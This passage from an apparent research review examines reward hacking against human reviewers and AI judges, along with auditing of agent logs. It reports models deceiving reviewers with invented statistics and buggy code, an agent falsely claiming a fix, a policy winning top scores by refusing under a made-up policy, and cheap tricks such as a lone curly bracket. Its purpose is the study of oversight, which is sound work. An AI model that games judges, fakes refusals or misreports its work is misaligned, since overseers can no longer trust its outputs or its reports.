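Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in problem difficulty can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, reviewers ended up doing worse than random guessing.

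Programming reviewers put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs could still pass every test a reviewer wrote, even though the reviewer wrote those tests after training had finished. In one example, the reviewers' tests caught errors in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but missed those in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8 percent. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so reviewers struggled to follow the logic and relied on their tests. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented statistics that reviewers found persuasive.

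As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. These models got more answers right and misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong. Since the training method was the same and the reward was better, the problem came from the gap between the proxy and the goal.

A developer who tested the programming reviewers before training would have measured an error rate of about 31 percent and planned around it. That rate was accurate for the programs the model wrote at the time, but training then changed the programs. The paper points out that spot checks by the developer have the same weakness, because developers are human reviewers too.

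The researchers also tried bypassing the reviewer with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had used one to detect faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, and it scored 99.3 percent on a scale where guessing gets 50. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the models that had picked up the habit from ordinary training.

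These experiments used long-outdated models with 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 more recent models and found that 44 percent of the effects had largely disappeared, including six of the eleven concerning sycophancy and deception. They tested finished models, though, while the result here concerns training against a weak reviewer. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but training could still favour the mistakes that reviewers miss. More skilled reviewers with more time might miss fewer, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this, and it would bring the cost of a review closer to that of redoing the work.

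### What a second opinion is worth

When no answer key exists, researchers often compare a reviewer with other reviewers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does this for AI models. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its score is the share of its picks that match those of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard that researcher's discussion.

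The researchers' first impressions agreed only 53 percent of the time, close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49 percent. It rose to 68 percent among post-discussion judgments that a researcher marked as strongly confident, but only 65 of 353 comparisons met that condition. Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the two scores and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77 percent of the time.

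The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of pairs at its highest effort setting and 48 percent at its lowest. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 attempts out of 100, so Fable 5's best score was barely above chance and the other models' scores were within the range expected from guessing. No model came close to the 77 percent estimated for researchers.

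Some of the models' errors came from irrelevant features of the test. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

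The figures 77 and 60 measure only agreement, not the quality of research judgment. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better. Whenever two reviewers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 23 percent of pairs, their average accuracy can be at most 88.5 percent. It could be as low as 11.5 percent if they were both wrong on every pair they agreed on. Agreement is therefore consistent with almost any level of accuracy. Frequent disagreement does limit accuracy, and the raw agreement of 53 percent means that two of these researchers, working alone, could average at most 76.5 percent.

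Agreement between reviewers is stronger evidence that they are right if they make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers who are each right with probability p then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 77 percent implies that p is about 87 percent, assuming they do better than chance. Reviewers from one small field are unlikely to err independently, because they have read the same papers and share ideas about good work. For example, reviewers as a group overrated the AI-written research ideas that experts later carried out.

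The *TASTE* researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. That is ten minutes per proposal, the same time Wen and colleagues' reviewers had for a single program. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*TasteVal* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring research taste on experimental results. Its human experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models. The best human attempt became the expert baseline, which the strongest model beat. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because choosing between safety proposals and steering a series of experiments are different skills. But *TasteVal*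 is a reason to doubt that a low agreement score means poor judgment. It can score results only because its tasks produce them within the budget, which many safety proposals would not.

Baig and colleagues' recordings of the discussions give some idea of how far better documentation could help. In 17 percent of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Pointing to a page of the proposal or the earlier work can settle these. No document about a proposal can settle the 23 percent that came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, or the 21 percent that came from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count.

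### Reading the record of the work

A reviewer can check more in a finished piece of work than in a proposal. An AI agent leaves behind commands, error messages and files, which a reviewer can read to see what the agent did without redoing the work.

In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps an AI reviewer. They made 281 tasks from employees' real sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. People labelled the outcome of each task as finished, partly finished, failed or unclear. One AI auditor saw only the task, the grading criteria and the agent's final output. Another also saw summaries of the agent's tool use, data about the run, and the results of a program written to check that task.

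| | Output only | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as the human | 31.7% | 81.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.128 | 0.748 |
| Unfinished work marked as done | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Finished work not marked as done | 64.9% | 12.3% |
| Rule violations missed | 29.7% | 11.4% |

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures imply that the output-only auditor would have matched about 22 percent of the human labels by chance. It matched 31.7 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.13.

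An agent's final message is weak evidence of either success or failure. In one task, agents had to fix an error message that could leak login tokens. In some runs, the agent deleted functions that the program needed, then wrote a plausible summary saying the leak was fixed. But the output-only auditor more often made the opposite mistake of withholding credit from agents that had done the job, which makes sense if it couldn't see the files they had changed.

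The comparison doesn't show how much the logs contributed, because the full-evidence auditor also saw the checking programs' results and could have done well partly by repeating them. Lv and colleagues use those programs, not the AI auditor, to rank models. Such an auditor would be most useful on tasks that have no checking program, but the experiment didn't test it on those.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce the main results of 100 machine-learning papers. For each paper, they chose one number in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42 percent on a set of satellite images, along with the conditions for measuring it and how close a run had to come to it. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, then graded each run from its logs and files.

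The auditor had instructions to treat the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims. It traced each reported number to the command that produced it and checked that the agent had used the right data and settings. If the logs weren't enough to check a claim, the auditor wrote its own scoring script and recalculated the number from the agent's saved outputs. For an image classifier, that would mean comparing the saved predictions with the correct labels. The auditor never repeated the training or the experiment. A serious violation, such as copying the number from the paper, set the score to zero.

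A reproduction could use up to 96 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, while the auditor could get through the logs in minutes. The auditor accepted 73 of the 400 attempts. Three human graders who hadn't seen its scores also judged the 396 runs that had started, and their verdicts matched the auditor's with an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's accepted runs that the graders also accepted with the share of the graders' accepted runs that the auditor also accepted. If those two shares were equal, the graders would have rejected about 13 of the 73 runs that the auditor accepted.

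The human graders used the same rubric as the auditor, so the F1 score is another measure of agreement. Only one person graded each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Still, agreement about whether a log contains a certain command is worth more than agreement about whether an idea is promising, because anyone can check the log.

Reviews that look only at a finished paper are much less reliable. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a system whose AI-written papers averaged 6.1 out of 10 from AI reviewers and 3.8 from people. In another, the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to a human original ranged from 14 to 82 percent, depending on which model judged them.

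### When a summary replaces the source

Execution logs are long, so one model could extract the important evidence and another could decide from the extract. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested this approach on 1,500 pairs of answers with available human preferences. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, compared each pair in four ways and in both orders, making 24,000 judgments in total.

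| What the judge could see when deciding | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Tokens per judgment, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Both answers, with instructions to set out evidence first | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Only a written record of the evidence from both answers | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Only two records, written separately for each answer | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

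Setting out the evidence made almost no difference while the judge could still see the answers. Removing the answers lowered agreement by 4 to 6 points, even though the same model had just written the record while seeing both answers. The judge also became less consistent. Reversing the order of the answers changed Claude's verdict in 18.9 percent of cases, up from 10.9 percent under ordinary judging, and GPT-5's in 15.9 percent, up from 8.3 percent.

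The likely reason is that the record leaves things out. People had given reasons for their preferences, and an AI annotator checked whether Claude's explanations mentioned the deciding reason. The explanations did so 73.4 percent of the time under ordinary judging and 65.2 percent when Claude had only the record. A judge that can't return to the answers can't recover a missing point. Singh notes that the experiment changed several things at once, including the number of calls to the model, so it can't prove that lost information was the cause. It also measures agreement with preferences, not correctness.

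This doesn't conflict with the other two experiments. Lv and colleagues gave their auditor evidence in addition to the output. The *RECLAIM* auditor could open the raw files and run new calculations on them whenever the logs were unclear. In all three experiments, judges either did better with more access to the original material or had that access throughout. Singh recommends keeping the record as an aid to the decision and letting the judge also look at the source.

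### An example of an audited claim

Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, invent an example of a claim that is easy to misjudge. An AI research agent reports that its new method beats an existing method, the baseline, by 5.8 points, scoring 58.1 compared with 52.3 on the test portion of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The agent has saved the logs and settings for both runs.

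| Question | Relevant part of the record | Can the record settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the new method score 58.1? | A log line with the value 0.581, and a run number | Yes, if the log is genuine |
| Does the 5.8-point difference follow? | Log lines with 0.581 and 0.523 | Yes, by subtraction |
| Did both methods face the same problems? | Settings that name "test" for one run and "test_v1" for the other | Yes: they used different sets |
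| How big is the gain on the same problems? | Nothing | No, someone has to rerun the baseline |
| Is MATH the right test for this claim? | Nothing | No |

The first two answers support the agent's claim, and a hurried reviewer might stop there. The third undermines it, since the older method may have scored lower only because it was run on a different version of the test. In Qian and Ge's illustration, comparing the two settings takes about three seconds, while rerunning the new method would take around 40 minutes of computing time and produce 58.1 again. The rerun would miss the error, because redoing work is a strong check only if the reviewer redoes the part that is wrong.

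The answer to the last question depends on what the agent claims. If it claims only a higher score on MATH, then MATH is the right test by definition. If it claims that the method makes models better at mathematical reasoning, someone has to judge whether these problems represent the reasoning that matters, and whether a model could score higher on them without reasoning better. More detailed logs wouldn't help with that judgment. Qian and Ge want auditors to declare in advance which property they are checking, what evidence they will accept and how much risk they will tolerate. Two auditors who reach different verdicts could then see whether they disagree about the facts or about the standard, though choosing the standard would still take judgment.

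Qian and Ge divide the resources an audit needs into those for putting work into a checkable form, running the checks, and finding out whether the checks can be trusted. The last part, which is easy to forget, included having people grade 396 runs by hand in *RECLAIM*. A developer who switched to a new auditor or very different agents would have reason to test the checks again.

### Whether the recorded work mattered

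A complete and accurate record can show that an agent ran its experiments without showing that they contributed to the result. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, imagine an agent that runs 87 experiments and then submits a high-scoring program. Logs can confirm that all 87 took place, but an identical agent might have written an equally good program from the starting information alone, in which case the experiments added nothing.

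Their protocol tests this with fresh agents. Each gets the same model, tools, budget and starting data as the original, along with any web pages the original read, but none of its experimental results. In two audits on real datasets, none of 96 fresh attempts matched the original score. If n independent attempts all fail, then with 99 percent confidence the true chance of success is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/n),

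which is 4.7 percent for n = 96. The researchers had set 5 percent as the limit beforehand, so the result passed.

Anyone can recompute that verdict from the stored scores using a fixed rule, so a frozen record loses nothing here. But producing the scores took 96 new attempts at the task, so the auditors repeated much of the work to find out whether the experiments mattered. These were also fairly easy cases, because the scored output was a table of 16 values and the original agent's experiments had supplied eight of them directly.

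### Who keeps the record

All of this assumes that the record is genuine, but the system under review usually produces it. Qian and Ge point out that a record can mislead by accident, through deliberate fabrication, or because training has favoured whatever the auditor tends to accept. They suggest that training could reward models for making their main claims easy to check, as some methods that pair a *prover* with a *verifier* already try to do. They also warn that a model could learn to game the audit information instead, which would make that information another proxy open to reward hacking.

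Neither Lv and colleagues nor Salunkhe and colleagues trained an agent against their auditor, so their agreement figures correspond to the error rates of Wen and colleagues' reviewers before training, when the model had not yet adapted to them. Faking logs is harder than writing a persuasive argument, particularly if the agent can't edit them. But an auditor that reads logs is still an AI judge, and policies trained against AI judges learn to exploit them.

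Ning and colleagues assume in their protocol that whoever supplies the evidence may be acting strategically. They call for an independent authority to approve the question, keep the final test secret, and register the records before the work begins. Missing runs, substituted models and altered files would then show up as mismatches with what the authority holds. In their own audits, the researchers had no such authority and collected and checked the records themselves, so they issued no formal certificates.

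## AI judges deceived by the models they train

An AI judge is a language model that reads an output and grades it. Unlike the reward models described earlier, it follows written instructions and can work through an answer in writing before grading it. Developers can tell it to check facts, ignore flattery or watch for tricks, so it should be harder to fool.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether written reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose reasoning anyone can read. It scored about 164,000 answers to ordinary requests from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning judges first learned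 to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. They then practised with a reward of

1 − (their score − gold score)² / 81,

so an exact match earned 1, a miss by three points earned 0.89, and the largest possible miss earned 0.

The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on these judges' scores, for up to 1,200 steps. During these runs, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

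Non-reasoning judges produced the familiar overoptimisation curve. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores eventually collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested. With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Going by these scores alone, reasoning appears to have prevented overoptimisation.

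### Refusals that earned top marks

The researchers then read the answers. One request was for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. A model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 replied that "platform policy" didn't allow it to write text, including essays. It added a line suggesting that its response had ended, and then a note that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. Then it made up a policy banning essays, texts of any length and questions about habits, and repeated several times that the request violated it.

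The gold judge treated the invented policy as a real rule and concluded that a refusal was the correct response. It wrote "There's no adversarial content" and gave the answer a 9. The trained model used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

The judge's instructions already included defences against such tricks. They marked where the answer began and ended, and required the judge to treat everything in between as part of the answer and to rate any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

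The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent and o4-mini at 79.8 percent. It scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's harder technical questions, and policies built on the other two starting models did less well.

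Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder questions. It had learned to extend the user's request with requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

A small policy found both tricks by trial and error, and they worked against much more capable models, though newer judges might catch them.

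### Why agreement on a fixed test set is not enough

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
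| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Followed the non-reasoning pattern |
| 8B, copied reasoning, medium length | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
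| 8B, copied reasoning, short | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

The judge that agreed most with the gold judge was a non-reasoning one that received criteria from the gold judge for each request, but policies still learned to exploit it. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than either 14B judge did, yet policies trained with it received high scores from the gold judge. A fixed test set can't reveal this difference because its answers come from models that never trained against the judge.

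By the gold judge's standard, policies did better on average as their judges' reasoning got longer, from 43 tokens per judgment in the short version to 200 in the medium and 982 in the long. But reasoning helped much less when a judge learned it by trial and error, with only the gold scores as a guide. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. One possible explanation is that the copies inherited the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards, so whatever fooled a copy also fooled the original. If so, the rising gold scores partly measured how similar the two judges' weaknesses were.

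The creative-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) fit this explanation, although they at first seem to contradict Liu and colleagues. Reasoning judges again agreed better with the gold judge on a fixed test set, but non-reasoning judges trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The gold judge was a non-reasoning model, so the reasoning judges had no reasoning to copy and the non-reasoning judges resembled it more closely. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the judges may share preferences, but haven't tested this. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from non-reasoning judges' policies opened with the same line.

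#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reach the correct verdict for bad reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks a sympathetic reply over a cold, clinical one, but explains that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. This counts as a success on a test set, but in training it would teach a policy to write bulleted lists.

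The researchers trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, each with a different judge. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, but one policy kept improving on tests of science, coding and other skills while the other's performance collapsed. On one benchmark, the judge used to train the policy that collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 percent for the other judge and 38 percent for gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the refusal experiment. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, supplied the reference reasons and decided whether each explanation matched them, so these rates depend on its judgments.

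Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its benchmark accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but also raised its rate of unsound reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Rewarding sound reasons as well lowered that rate to 29.2 percent. Lai and colleagues report that judges trained this way also produced better policies.

#### What test accuracy can predict

Accuracy on a fixed test set is still useful for ruling out bad judges. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for successful training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) paired two small policies with AI judges in 12 combinations and trained the policies on school mathematics problems. The judges had no answer key. The policies tended to exploit a judge less if it was better at distinguishing right from wrong answers at the start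 (rank correlation −0.69).

The correlation leaves a lot unexplained. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different model family, initially accepted between 16 and 28 percent of one policy's wrong answers. After 100 steps of training, they accepted 47, 76 and 89 percent. In one accepted answer, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

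None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. Training on the true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain for the smaller policy.

Wang could measure the damage without using another judge because mathematics problems have known answers, which open-ended tasks lack. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and the metrics used to evaluate finished systems do the same job and share the same weaknesses. Researchers who check one AI judge with another should therefore also read a sample of the outputs, which is how the deception in the refusal experiment was discovered.

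### Adding more judges

Training a model on its own judgments can produce wrong answers that also deceive a panel of different judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on those verdicts. Zhou limited the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that there would be many wrong answers it could learn to make convincing. Training raised the share of its own answers that the model approved from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still approved 55 percent of the wrong answers. The judges all responded to how plausible an answer looked, and training had made the wrong answers more plausible.

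A better remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before it used the one under review. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. Telling it to recompute the answer had not been enough, because the answer under review influenced its calculation. If the judge works independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake.

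This remedy requires the judge to redo the task, and it needs an answer short enough to match exactly. A judge that writes its own essay first still has to decide whether a different essay is good. Under Arena-Hard's instructions for its harder questions, the judge already has to write its own answer before comparing the others, but the Llama policy that added requirements still scored 86.2 percent there.

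### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Some flaws in AI judges are easy to find in advance. Some judges that grade mathematics accept a lone curly bracket as a solution, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, even when they have the correct answer to compare against. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of these tricks a policy will exploit first.

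A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes rewards it. The researchers multiply the two rates to get the trick's *exposure*, which they express as the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts.

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 1 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time succeeds about 1.5 times per step on average. A trick that appears in 4 percent of answers and fools the judge 30 percent of the time succeeds about 3.1 times, so the policy should find it first even though each attempt is half as likely to work.

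The researchers tested this with 14 known tricks, seven judges and a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. On its own, the policy used the tricks only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so they planted each trick in the policy's fine-tuning examples at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent. They rotated the rates so that every trick was rare in some runs and common in others. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured how often the policy used each trick and how often each judge accepted it.

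The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the one the policy used most often in only two. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect it. One judge with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3 percent accuracy, was exploited in one.

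The researchers recorded predictions in advance and tested them in ten more runs. In six, they planted only two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different winners, and exposure was correct every time. In the other four, they blocked one trick with a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted which trick would succeed first in three of the four. Blocking the previous winner delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy found another trick. A developer who patches flaws one at a time may therefore gain very little.

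Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Few answers to a hard problem earn a reward, so a trick that the judge accepts scores well above the average. Training therefore reinforced each rewarded answer to a hard problem about 2.6 times as strongly as one to an easy problem.

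These results come from one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and tricks the researchers planted. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a trick that the judge accepted more often took over later. The biggest limitation is that someone has to list the tricks beforehand. Nobody would have listed a refusal that cites an invented policy, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues the gold scores began to rise sharply only after hundreds of steps. The method is better suited to screening out judges with known flaws, which remain common. Of two Qwen judges released in 2026, one accepted the curly bracket on 84.7 percent of problems, while the other accepted each trick on at most 1.5 percent.

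### The case for AI judges

Developers use AI judges despite these failures because people can't grade enough answers. Each full run by Liu and colleagues required at least 1.2 million grades. One person working full time would need about 30 years to do that at three minutes per grade, the time limit for reviewers in Wen and colleagues' reading task. The reasoning judge finished in about five days, but it used 32 graphics processors, as much hardware as was used to train the policy itself.

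AI judges can also grade work that has no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives summaries of long documents and open-ended research as examples. One judge can cover many such tasks and weigh competing goals, so no one has to write a separate reward function for each.

Training on an AI judge's verdicts can produce real gains before reward hacking begins. As a baseline, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, using a smaller Gemini model as the only judge. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the validation problems itself, and the model being trained started slightly below that. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, compared with 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers, so training on the judge's verdicts produced more than half of the improvement that training on the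 true answers did. Accuracy then declined as the model learned to exploit the judge. The researchers could see the peak because they had the true answers, but a developer without them wouldn't know when to stop training.

The danger also depends on how often the policy is already right. Zhou derives a limit from the two kinds of error a judge can make. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. Then

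approval rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am,

which can't exceed 1 − a. When the policy was right about 21 percent of the time, the judge could overstate its accuracy by at most 79 percentage points, and after training it did so by 73.5. When the policy could reason at length and was right 84 percent of the time, the limit was 16 points and the actual gap was 8.6. An AI judge is therefore safer on tasks the policy mostly gets right, though such tasks also leave less to learn.

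Larger judges can also help, though the benefit varies between methods. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues got the highest gold ratings with a 14-billion-parameter judge, the largest they tried. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), however, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged its own answers did nearly as well on four open-ended benchmarks as policies trained with judges of up to 30 billion parameters.

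Training can also tolerate many errors if they are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to a reward based on program tests. With 5 percent of good programs rejected and 5 percent of bad ones accepted, the best average test score was 0.892. With both rates at 30 percent, it was 0.869. At 50 percent the verdicts carry no information, and the best score was still 0.781, so most of the score probably didn't depend on the verdicts. The improvement over 0.781 with 30 percent errors was about four-fifths of the improvement with 5 percent errors.

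Real judges' errors follow patterns that a policy can learn. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studied AI judges that checked coding models for cheating during training. Idealised judges produced better policies as their accuracy rose, but realistic judges produced worse policies than this trend predicted. The realistic judges were more likely to miss a cheating program if it included reassuring comments or printed "All tests passed!"

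## Rubrics that split quality into separate criteria

An AI judge that gives one overall grade has to decide what matters and how good the answer is, and a clever answer can influence both decisions. With a rubric, a person, or often another model, decides what matters in advance by writing a list of weighted criteria for each request. The judge only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

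*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants suggestions for hikes in the Ozarks. Its rubric replaces the vague question "Is this a good reply?" with specific ones, such as whether the reply recommends five to eight hikes and whether it orders them from shortest to longest. The example reply passes six of seven questions and fails one because its headings are bold but not italic or underlined. A developer can see where the reply lost credit, which they couldn't tell from a reward model's single score.

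Developers also use rubrics for work that has no answer key. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each.

### Scoring one answer

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each undesirable criterion a negative weight and calculate

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights),

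ignoring the minus signs. Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. An invented rubric for this question might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Does answer A do this? | Does answer B do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek urgent care | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature accurately | 3 | Yes | No |
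| Mentions keeping the baby hydrated | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends aspirin, which is unsafe for babies | −3 | No | No |

Answer A scores (3 + 2 + 3) / 12 = 0.67 and answer B scores (4 + 3) / 12 = 0.58, so A wins even though it leaves out the most important advice. Even a blank answer would score 0.25 for not recommending aspirin.

HealthBench instead subtracts points for undesirable content and divides by the desirable points alone, which gives 0.56 and 0.44. This changes the scores but not the order of the answers. Training compares answers to the same question, so the choice of formula matters much less than the choice of criteria and weights.

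A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion (*verifier failure*) or because an answer can meet all the criteria without being good (*rubric-design failure*). Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two separately.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. For each subject, they trained once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

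Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions per subject. They picked out the criteria that the training verifier credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the new credits have a total weight of 200 and all three members reject credits weighing 130, the exploitation rate is 65 percent.

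| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, both verifiers wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly withheld it. In science, the weak verifier wrongly gave credit in 19.8 percent of its judgments and wrongly withheld it in 4.4 percent. Optimisation favours the first kind of mistake because it increases the policy's reward. In medicine, the exploitation rate for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

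A noisy verifier will have a positive exploitation rate even if the policy learns nothing, because the verifier's mistakes vary between checkpoints. The rate could also rise because real improvement slows down, which leaves mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. But the policy trained with the weak verifier did get worse on HealthBench, an outside measure. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

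The panel isn't a perfect standard either. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared AI graders with human experts on about 3,200 judgments per subject, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 on a version of F1 that averages over passes and fails. The strong verifier scored 80 and the weak one about 75. This comparison gives no reason to trust the panel over the strong verifier, so some of the 15 to 28 percent could be the panel's mistakes.

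Judges can differ much more in accuracy on difficult criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their accuracy ranged from 56 to 85 percent, where guessing would get 50.

#### Three ways to misread a criterion

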